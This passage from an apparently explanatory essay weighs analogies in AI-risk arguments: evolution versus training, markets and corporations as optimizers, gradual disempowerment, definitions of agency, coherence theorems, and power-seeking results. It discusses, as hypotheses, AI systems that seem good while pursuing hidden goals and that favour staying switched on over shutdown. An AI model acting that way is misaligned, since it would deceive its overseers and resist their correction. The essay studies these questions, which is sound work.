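The mathematics doesn't establish this premise. Frank's law covers both processes because it covers any change. Whitelam and colleagues proved an equivalence that applies only when both processes change the same parameters under the same error function, and evolving a genome and training a neural network don't meet that condition.

Simplicia's main argument against the premise is that AI training is much more tightly constrained than evolution was. Evolution selected only for surviving copies of genes, so even a strange mix of drives would do if it produced enough copies. Developers, by contrast, give a network billions of examples of what to output. She thinks the simplest program that predicts the next word of a web page is probably just a predictor, not an agent that schemes to make the words around it easier to predict. In that case, training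 produced what developers trained for.

Doomimir answers that this doesn't cover the next stage, when developers use reinforcement learning to make the model answer as they would like. Simplicia thinks a little reinforcement learning is safe, because most of the model's abilities come from imitating human text, and trainers often penalize answers that the original model would almost never have given. Her argument depends on how much of the training is reinforcement learning, and since 2024 developers have relied on it more, particularly to teach models to reason and write programs. Researchers can directly investigate what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

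Doomimir and Simplicia also discuss animal breeding, where, unlike in evolution, someone chose the objective. Farmers have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock, but Doomimir points out that when breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay fewer. Simplicia replies that this would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought carefully about what was being selected. A hen can outperform the others by laying more eggs or by bullying them, and the breeder's measure rewarded both. If breeders compared whole coops instead, a hen would no longer gain by bullying her neighbors.

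The hens are a better precedent for AI than human evolution because they show that a measure can go wrong even when an intelligent person chooses it. But they don't support the general premise, because breeders sometimes got what they wanted and sometimes didn't, depending on the measure and the variation available.

Davis's characters finally argue about whether "We train for X and get X" is ever an acceptable step in a plan for making AI safe. Simplicia says it depends on X and on the training. Her favorite example is a network trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Researchers examined its internal calculations and found that it had learned an algorithm for this kind of addition instead of just memorizing answers. Doomimir accepts that training can work like this for arithmetic. He would expect the shortest program that adds correctly for all numbers up to some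 enormous limit to work above the limit too. He denies that the same is true of good intentions, because a system that trainers have optimized to seem good will seem good to them whatever it pursues.

Doomimir's last point matters because it would explain away almost any reassuring behavior. But a system with good intentions would also seem good, so the point doesn't show that the system is pursuing something else. Neither side can settle the matter by citing evolution. Simplicia's network was convincing because researchers looked inside it.

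Hanson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning would also condemn our own descendants. His objection bears on this premise too, because anyone who replies that AI systems differ from children in some relevant way has accepted that the differences between optimizers matter.

### From human abilities to AI abilities

Some people use evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI's abilities as well as a divergence in its goals. Human brains changed gradually for millions of years, and then people developed farms, cities and rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards. They argue that AI training will likewise produce an inner learner that improves much faster than training can improve it, and that methods of controlling the system won't keep up. They call this the "sharp left turn".

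Pope attributes the human leap to culture. If a brain makes two small updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. In most species, nearly all of that learning dies with the animal. Once humans could teach their children, some of it survived. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes did. His inputs are guesses, but even if they made the estimate 1,000 times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster.

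On this explanation, the leap happened because almost everything that evolution's learners learned had been going to waste. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than dividing it among millions of small models that they then delete. They do train most new models from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the earlier work would add relatively little.

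Researchers have also tried nested learning in AI. One method spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer process, far below the ratio of billions that Pope attributes to evolution. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts altogether. He compares the case to a car company whose cars sometimes exploded because the owners had fitted land mines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should worry about fires, but they can't learn anything about fires from those explosions.

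His conclusion depends on the second condition, that the cause is absent. Language models already learn within a conversation and lose what they learned when it ends. If a system saved those lessons for later copies, as people do by writing books, it would recover some of that lost learning. The gain would depend on how much models learn this way, which researchers can measure without reference to evolution.

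Pope doesn't rule out very rapid progress, since he thinks AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new data for themselves much faster than human scientists do. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and he thinks developers can study early forms of both. This matters for policy because a researcher who expects a repeat of human history would look for a sudden change within a single training run, whereas Pope's two mechanisms would appear across many runs.

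### Possible or to be expected?

The argument from evolution can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another. One example is enough to establish this, and humans are one. Turner used evolution to make the same point when he denied that training on reward must produce a system that wants reward. Simplicia agrees immediately and calls the opposite view a really dumb idea.

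The strong conclusion is that we should expect trained AI systems to diverge from what their trainers wanted. The single case of human evolution can't establish this, because nobody knows whether humans are a typical product of optimization.

Doomimir's reason is that few of the goals an AI system could have would lead to a good future. If a good future requires goals that are correct to 100 bits, only about one possibility in 10³⁰ would do, and he thinks current training methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia doubts that the goals need to be so precise. If someone reconstructed a lost Shakespeare play and got some of the lines wrong, most of its value might survive.

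The figure of 100 bits, like any number of bits, also depends on how we count the possibilities. If we count every describable goal equally, almost all of them are bizarre, just as almost all of the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems are noise. But training starts from human text and favors whatever its examples reinforce, rather than drawing goals at random from such a list, so what matters is how often training produces a goal other than the intended one.

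A narrower category supports a more useful prediction. It consists of cases where the process could not favor its target over something that reliably accompanied it, and the two later occurred separately. On the savanna, sweetness and useful calories nearly always occurred together, so a drive for one served as well as a drive for the other. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, every door in training was red.

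Someone could define this category without mentioning minds or goals, as training in which a simpler feature always appears with the target. An engineer can look for such features in the training data before release, and can add examples of blue doors if every door is red. The prediction could also fail, since a network might learn to look for doors even if every door in training is red. But finding these features is much harder when the target is honesty than when it is a door.

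## Markets and firms as optimizers

Writers who group evolution with AI training often add markets to the group. Economists make two separate claims when they describe markets as optimizing. One is that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit, which is about the behavior of individual firms. The other is that competitive markets distribute goods efficiently, which is about the outcome for a whole economy.

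### Behaving as if

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists didn't need to assume that firms try to maximize profit. Every business decision has a range of possible results, so nobody can pick the most profitable choice in advance. But firms that lose money close, whatever their reasoning. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving. If the gasoline is moved to another road, the traffic will move there too, though no traveler has changed route.

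On this account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, which only requires doing better than its actual competitors. A firm can therefore survive while performing poorly if its competitors perform worse. Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example in which a million pairs of people toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The fact that a company has lasted a century is therefore no evidence of foresight unless we know how many companies started out.

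In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists could predict what firms do by assuming that they maximize their expected returns, just as one could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he had solved the equations of motion. Firms that happen to act that way gain resources, and the others lose them. This is a stronger claim than Alchian's. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a collection on evolutionary ideas in business strategy, points out that Alchian expected selection to produce only firms that were better than their competitors.

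*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) argues that selection favors maximizers only if firms' behavior persists and profitable firms grow. These are Lewontin's conditions of heredity and differential reproduction again. Suppose half of an industry's capital is in firms whose method earns 10% a year, and half is in firms whose method loses 10%. If every firm keeps its method and reinvests what it earns, the better method will have 88% of the capital after ten years. Its share will stay at about 50% if firms instead pick a method at random each year, or at 50% if owners withdraw all profits and make up all losses.

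Selection also tests a firm's habits only in conditions that have occurred. A shop that sets its prices 30% above cost may, by accident, be charging the most profitable price. If demand changes, the shop may keep the same markup and no longer behave like a maximizer. Economists often use the theory that firms maximize profit to predict how they will respond to something new, such as a tax, but past selection gives the least support to such predictions. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) extended Winter's criticism by asking what it means to maximize.

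Selection can also choose only among the variants that arise. Most animals share the genes that lay out the body, and according to *Natural and Economic Selection* (Schwesinger, 2013), no fundamentally new body plan has appeared since the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. Schwesinger applies the same reasoning to firms, whose members have limited mental capacity and an evolved sense of fairness. If no one could run a perfectly calculating firm, even strong competition wouldn't produce one.

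### How strongly markets select

Competition leaves large differences in productivity between firms. Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top for productivity made almost twice as much as one near the bottom from the same labor, machines and materials. In 2008 he, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger found that among factories making simple products such as ice, bread and sugar, the less productive were more likely to close, but demand for a factory's output affected its survival more than productivity did. In a 2015 study of manufacturers in the United States and three European countries, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found that a firm's productivity relative to its rivals explained little of its growth.

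These findings fit Alchian's claim better than Friedman's. Markets select on profit, and an inefficient factory can be profitable if it is the only one nearby.

Selection might work better in financial markets, where money passes directly from people who forecast badly to people who forecast well. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that if traders can bet on every possible outcome and the economy's total resources stay within limits, a trader's long-run survival depends only on her patience and the accuracy of her forecasts, not on her attitude to risk.

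In a simple version of the model, it rains on 60% of days. One trader always puts the chance of rain at 60%, and another puts it at 50%. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth each day, the accurate trader's wealth grows relative to the other's by about 2% a day on average, and she eventually owns almost everything. But if she spends 5% of her wealth each day and he spends only 2%, his lower spending gives him an advantage of about 3% a day, which outweighs hers from accuracy, and he eventually owns almost everything. When traders can't bet on every outcome, a mistaken trader can survive without being more patient. An optimist, for instance, may save more because he overestimates what his savings will earn.

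### Efficient allocations

The second claim is the first welfare theorem, which states that a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It assumes that buyers and sellers take prices as given, that firms maximize profit, that people always want a little more of something, and that there is a market for everything that affects them. Factory smoke violates the last condition if the people downwind can't charge the factory for it.

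To prove this, suppose a planner finds a rearrangement that makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as their incomes. So the whole rearrangement costs more than total income. But total income equals the value of all resources plus the largest profits firms can make at those prices, so the planner can't produce anything worth more.

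Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that selection doesn't reliably produce both as-if maximization and efficiency. The two are easy to treat as one claim because the theorem assumes as-if maximization. In their model, selection favored profit maximizers as long as firms could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, but the economy didn't always settle at an efficient allocation. Once outside investors could finance firms, selection sometimes failed to favor maximizers.

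Efficiency also doesn't define a single target, since an economy can be efficient whether one person owns nearly everything or wealth is equal. If we also assume that each extra unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the last, an equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. The weights are larger for richer people, and an economist can calculate them only after finding the equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't establish that prices will settle. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described an economy with three goods in which prices rise for scarce goods and fall for plentiful ones, yet cycle forever. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to think that a market would pass Flint's test of returning to a target after a disturbance.

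### Is a firm one agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent if it forms something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. A board of three directors shows why this is difficult.

| | Will customers buy it? | Can we afford the factory? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
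| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for building, and a majority votes not to build. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike, and always gives an answer, can rule out such contradictions. The board could vote only on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the results. It would then build the factory although two of the three directors think it shouldn't, and in that limited sense the company would have a view of its own.

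A firm can be an agent without having profit as its goal. A manager who owns 5% of the shares pays $50,000 of the cost of a $1 million office and enjoys all of it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed this conflict between owners and managers in 1976, and warned against treating a firm as a person. In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that when American states made hostile takeovers harder, the protected firms paid higher wages, closed fewer old factories, opened fewer new ones and became less profitable. Their earlier pursuit of profit had depended partly on the threat of a takeover.

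### Corporations as slow AI

Two science fiction writers compared corporations with AI in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A company may exist to make cars or beer, but without revenue it goes bust or a larger company buys it. He concluded that the history of companies shows what to expect from AI. Regulators made cars safer, but companies also influence their regulators, and law lags behind technology. For example, the European Union's rules on website cookies arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people.

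Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* restated Stross's argument as a claim about goal-directed nonhuman behavior in general, with corporations as the template. Part of the argument comes from a theory that creditors and competitors make every company need money, whatever it sells. An AI system would face similar pressure if its owner switched it off when it stopped earning. The lessons about lobbying and slow regulators rest instead on a resemblance between companies and AI systems. Companies lobby through people who understand the law and know the officials, and whether an AI system could do the same depends on the system.

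Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course is a good idea. Chiang thinks corporations lack it too, because capitalism teaches the people in charge to replace their own judgment with the market's. He concludes that technologists who fear such an AI are imagining their own companies.

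That conclusion rests on resemblance, and it is about the people who worry about AI rather than about machines. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole doesn't show that there are no black holes in space. In it, Scott Alexander preferred to class corporations and future AI together as "non-human optimizers". Facebook's employees know that people value friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and he expects a superintelligent AI to be similar. The shared category gives some support to this prediction, because a process that responds only to its score will ignore whatever the score leaves out. But it is difficult to show that a given company or AI system responds only to its score. Alexander also warned against taking the comparison too far.

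People draw opposite conclusions from comparing AI to corporations. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes a split along mostly political lines, with some people concluding that corporations need much tighter control. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds the comparison partly reassuring, because people already live with large, powerful systems that have their own goals and seek power, and they mostly keep the problems under control. Knowing that a system is powerful and has goals evidently doesn't settle whether people can control it.

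The usual reply, from Yudkowsky and others, is that corporations lack the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that Boeing designs better airplanes than any one of its engineers could, because many people can share the work, but that a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player. It adds that organizing employees doesn't make them think faster, and that they may refuse orders. A chief executive who had a rival assassinated would also bear the legal risk personally, while most of the gain would go to the company. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* likewise says corporations excel at work that divides into human-sized pieces.

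This reply weakens both Stross's alarm and Grace's reassurance wherever they depend on abilities that corporations lack, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have those abilities. Arbital compares real companies with an imagined machine that can improve its own algorithms and wants to turn everything into paperclips, so some of the differences are true by assumption. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* makes the opposite mistake of defining intelligence too broadly. It counts organizations as intelligent partly because economists can model them as having preferences, but an economist could do that for almost anything.

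### Do institutions serve people only while they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did the work, those reasons would weaken, even if every AI system followed its instructions. This argument does not depend on corporations being a kind of AI.

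An economy could be efficient in the sense of the first welfare theorem even if many people couldn't afford food because they owned little and could no longer sell their labor. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government which taxed AI companies and supported everyone else would have new leverage over its citizens and less need for their consent.

Kulveit and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on a claim about how institutions work, though they also use resemblance to support it. The claim does well on the first and third of the four checks, because researchers can measure how much a state depends on its citizens' taxes without looking at how it treats them, and the two might have turned out to be unrelated. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Political scientists dispute how strong this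 pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, while Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy since the 1970s, when governments took control of the revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Even a state rich in oil needs people for its army and police, so none of these cases tests what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

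The forecast also relies on market selection. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and eventually to disappear. The evidence on factories suggests that this could take a long time, since some factories survive beside rivals almost twice as productive. A much larger productivity gap could drive firms out faster. Selection also depends on relative performance, as in Alchian's race. If a law required oversight of every firm in a market, complying would not put any firm behind its rivals there, though foreign competitors might still gain. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

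Retired people are a partial counterexample to the claim about need. Many states pay them pensions although they no longer work, and they can vote for parties that protect those pensions. But the workers who pay for the pensions expect to retire one day too.

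## What counts as an agent

Many arguments about AI start from the claim that a system is an agent and conclude that it will protect itself, gather resources or stop people from switching it off. Whether that follows depends on what "agent" means, and the word has never had an agreed definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the problem to 1995, when the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak notion of agency and a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent acts on its own, deals with other agents, responds to its surroundings in time and takes the initiative. The stronger sense adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A program that books flights could be an agent in the weak sense, but that doesn't imply that it would try to stay switched on.

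### Predicting behavior from goals

People take what Dennett calls the intentional stance when they predict Deep Blue's play from its goal of winning. They assume that the computer has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behavior.

That seems to make agency depend on who is watching. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett replied by comparing goals to patterns in noisy pictures. Suppose 10,000 black and white dots form ten stripes, except that 100 random dots have the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits, but describing the stripes takes only a sentence, plus about 1,300 bits to list the 100 exceptions. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. Observers can still disagree, because one may prefer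 a short description with many exceptions and another may prefer a longer one with few exceptions.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best available step toward it. Each explanation gives the observed behavior some probability. If both start out equally plausible, Bayes's rule gives

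P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more likely under the agent explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 200 million times more likely under the device explanation. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, because few simple rules would have led it there.

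The classification also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. "Agent" was much more probable if the observer allowed for agents that occasionally change goals, and "device" was more probable if not. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their result a subjective probability. They put the thermostat on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". A falling stone is a device, since wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network in AlphaGo, a strong Go program, is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's parameters.

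### Changing what the actions do

A system's behavior alone doesn't show whether it has a goal, because the behavior might serve that goal by coincidence. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow about as well as it would if that were its goal. They therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay the same if somebody widened the pipe, but a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

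The main example in "Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30%. If someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing left gets the cheese 70% of the time instead. If the mouse has had time to learn this and still chooses right, it was not choosing right in order to get the cheese.

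Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone fails this test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still turn it on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, because a different environment would have produced a different network, but the finished network generally is not, because it no longer changes.

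In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative to choices the observer makes. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. The boundary of a person holding a stick might or might not include the stick. Whether an action originates in a system depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A fixed rule adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

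Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that agency is relative to a frame, and leave a formal proof to later work. Speed is also relative to a frame, but physicists can convert a speed measured on a train into one measured from the ground, so observers in both places can check whether they agree. Nobody has a similar conversion rule for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose the frame that gives the best predictions, which returns to Dennett's criterion of predictive success.

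### Thermostats, chess programs, chatbots and ants

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does assuming a goal help to predict it? (Dennett) | Barely | Yes, for its moves | Often, within one task | Yes, when it chooses a nest |
| Is the description by goals the better one? (Orseau and colleagues) | About equal | Yes | Only if the observer's list of goals includes the right one | Unclear; simple trail-following rules also explain a lot |
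| Does it adapt when its actions have new effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only if its search receives the new rules | Often, if someone describes the change in the conversation | Sometimes |

If stalemate became a win in chess, a program that looks ahead using a list of rules would play differently as soon as a programmer edited the list, but a network that picks moves without searching would need retraining. A chatbot's parameters are also fixed after training, but if a user tells it that the "archive" button now deletes files, it can stop pressing the button. A frozen network can therefore pass Kenton's test for any change that someone explains to it.

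Ant colonies give a mixed result, because whether a colony adopts a shorter route to food depends on when that route becomes available. In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues offered Argentine ants a short and a long bridge to food. Most colonies settled on the short one, because ants that took it came back sooner and strengthened its scent trail. When the experimenters added the short bridge only after a trail had formed on the long one, the ants mostly kept using the long one.

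An ant colony can also be more consistent than its members. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011 that single ants changed their preference between two nests when a third, clearly inferior nest was available, while colonies did not. Economists usually define an agent as a system that maximizes expected utility, so they treat consistent choice as the mark of an agent.

### Any behavior maximizes something

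An option's expected utility is the sum of the numerical values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should prefer it to a guaranteed outcome worth 4.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that utility has the same weakness as scores in general, since some choice of numbers fits any behavior. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let h be a whole history, meaning everything that happens and everything the creature does. Then define

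U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the creature would in fact take in that situation, and 0 otherwise

A creature that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function U that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to anything else. A similar function can be written for a rock, a broken thermostat or a robot that obeys every order, so defining an agent as something that maximizes a utility function excludes nothing unless there are limits on what U can depend on.

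A natural limit is that U depends only on results. Suppose a robot can stay in a room or spend one unit of battery charge to move. It chooses to go from the kitchen to the hall, then to the office, then back to the kitchen. If its utility depends only on the room and the charge, these choices imply

U(kitchen, 7) > U(office, 8) > U(hall, 9) > U(kitchen, 10)

If a robot chooses to leave the kitchen with 10 units of charge and return with 7, and its choices maximize a utility function U over location and charge, then it would rather be in the kitchen with 7 units than with 10. If we also assume that the robot never prefers to have less charge, no such U fits its behavior, so the theory rules that behavior out. But a security robot would make the same trip because its job is to patrol. The limit on U is an assumption about what the system cares about, and anyone who relies on it has to justify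 it for each system before observing the system's behavior.

### Do capable systems have to be coherent?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. Completeness requires that, for any two options, you prefer one or value them equally. Transitivity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse your preference between them. Continuity requires, roughly, that no option is infinitely better or worse than another.

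The coherence argument about AI adds that a system that violates these axioms will waste resources, so capable systems will satisfy them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the item they started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

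Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that people had been conflating the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with money-pump arguments. The theorem doesn't address losing money. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on substantive assumptions that could be false.

His main target was completeness. Suppose a system has no preference between a cruise and a ski trip, and adding $100 to the cruise doesn't create one. It starts with the cruise and the $100, swaps them for the ski trip, and then swaps the ski trip for the cruise without the money, losing $100. It could have avoided this by never choosing anything worse than an option it had already given up. The money pump works only if the system ignores what it turned down earlier.

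The objection matters in practice because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to lack a preference between shutting down earlier and later. Such a system wouldn't give anything up to influence when people switch it off. If competence required complete preferences, the proposal would fail for the most capable systems.

Adam Bales examined the same argument in a 2023 paper and also concluded that it fails, though he thought the way it fails teaches us something about how to model advanced AI. The argument also has a practical gap. A shopping program loses nothing by being open to a cycle of trades that nobody ever offers, so neither its developers nor its competitors put pressure on it to change.

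AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments describe a force toward coherence and not a logical requirement. A system that notices it is losing by its own standards has a reason to change. But as AI Impacts acknowledges, becoming coherent needn't make the system pursue anything recognizable. Training could supply the missing step. If developers reward a system for results, such as working programs, they have some reason to expect it to steer toward results, though the four axioms add little to that argument.

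### Do most goals favor staying switched on?

In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that for most goals the best plan tends to keep options open. They called this seeking power.

Suppose a machine first chooses whether to stay on or shut down, and then presses one of three buttons. If it is on, each button takes it to a different room, and if it is off, the buttons do nothing. There are four final states, "off" and the three rooms. If we assign values to the four states at random, a room will have the highest value three times out of four, so the best plan is usually to stay on. Turner's theorem covers much more complicated environments. It counts goals by shuffling the same values among the states, so it doesn't depend on a particular way of drawing goals at random.

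The result no longer holds if the goal can depend on the whole history. The machine has six possible sequences of choices, three that begin with staying on and three with shutting down. If we assign values to the sequences at random, staying on is best only half the time. So the theorem relies on the same restriction that gives expected utility its content.

The 2021 theorem also concerns the best possible plan for a goal, which training rarely finds. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision procedures that are not optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them toward other outcomes. The extended result still relies on counting settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Turner himself has objected to citing the 2021 theorem as evidence about what trained networks will do.

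J. Dmitri Gallow asked in 2024 what follows if an agent's basic desires are random. He found that such an agent would be biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and having more choices later, but not toward gathering resources or improving itself. He concluded that these biases give predictions of catastrophe weak support at best.

### Do general agents need a model of the world?

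Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that a system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The agent in their proof takes a goal as input and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible system on every goal up to a certain length.

The proof recovers the model by giving the system carefully chosen goals. Suppose a robot works with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pulls. The robot must achieve one of two outcomes in 100 pulls, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times, and its first move shows which it is attempting. A competent robot will choose "more than 60". As the threshold rises, the robot will switch to the "at most" goal at about 70. The switching point is an estimate of the door's probability of opening, so that information must be somewhere in the robot. Longer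 goals make the estimate more precise, and the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal's length. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses a similar procedure that mixes two environments in varying proportions until the best decision changes.

This theorem does well on the four checks. An experimenter can measure success across goals without looking for a model, and the model follows from the success. The conditions are demanding, though. The environment has to be fully visible to the system and its rules can't change, and the theorem doesn't cover systems that only handle goals one step long. Chatbots meet such conditions approximately at best. Since the goals come from outside, the theorem also gives no information about whether the system has goals of its own. (Cybernetics has an older theorem about regulators and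 models, with weaker support for conclusions like this one.)

### Is utility theory a deep theory?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned Yudkowsky about how much one can infer from abstractions of this kind. Their transcript begins with the 2008 debate about self-improving AI. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily in that debate on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and that abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been correct about self-improvement, but that he had missed a duller way for developers to get powerful AI sooner, which was to use far more computing power.

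Yudkowsky distinguished a wrong argument about the right subject from a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that any forecast also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even if the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should state the assumption openly. Testing it means applying the fourth check, whether the new case meets the conditions, to a whole future.

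Ngo then asked which successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo program as evidence, since evolution had trained creatures to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, whose most specific predictions, such as that people enjoy sex, are so familiar that nobody gives it credit for them. Ngo accepted that old facts can support a theory, but he thought people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits data they have already seen. He said deep theories usually yield insights in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as support for the theory, which seemed too easy to him.

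Their disagreement is easier to settle if we separate the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from its application to minds. The theorem is proved, so no observation could refute it or make it deeper. But the claim that minds of a certain kind approximately satisfy its axioms, with utilities that depend on results, could be false, so it needs the kind of evidence Ngo wanted. Yudkowsky said natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimizers. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions about them more worrying.

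Yudkowsky made one prediction in advance. He said that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to attach weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and to roughly multiply the two when it divides limited resources between plans. By 2025, researchers could test part of this on existing networks.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), showed language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one of each pair. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

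P(model chooses A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a distance into a probability. If A's average is higher by exactly the combined spread in the denominator, the model chooses A about 84% of the time.

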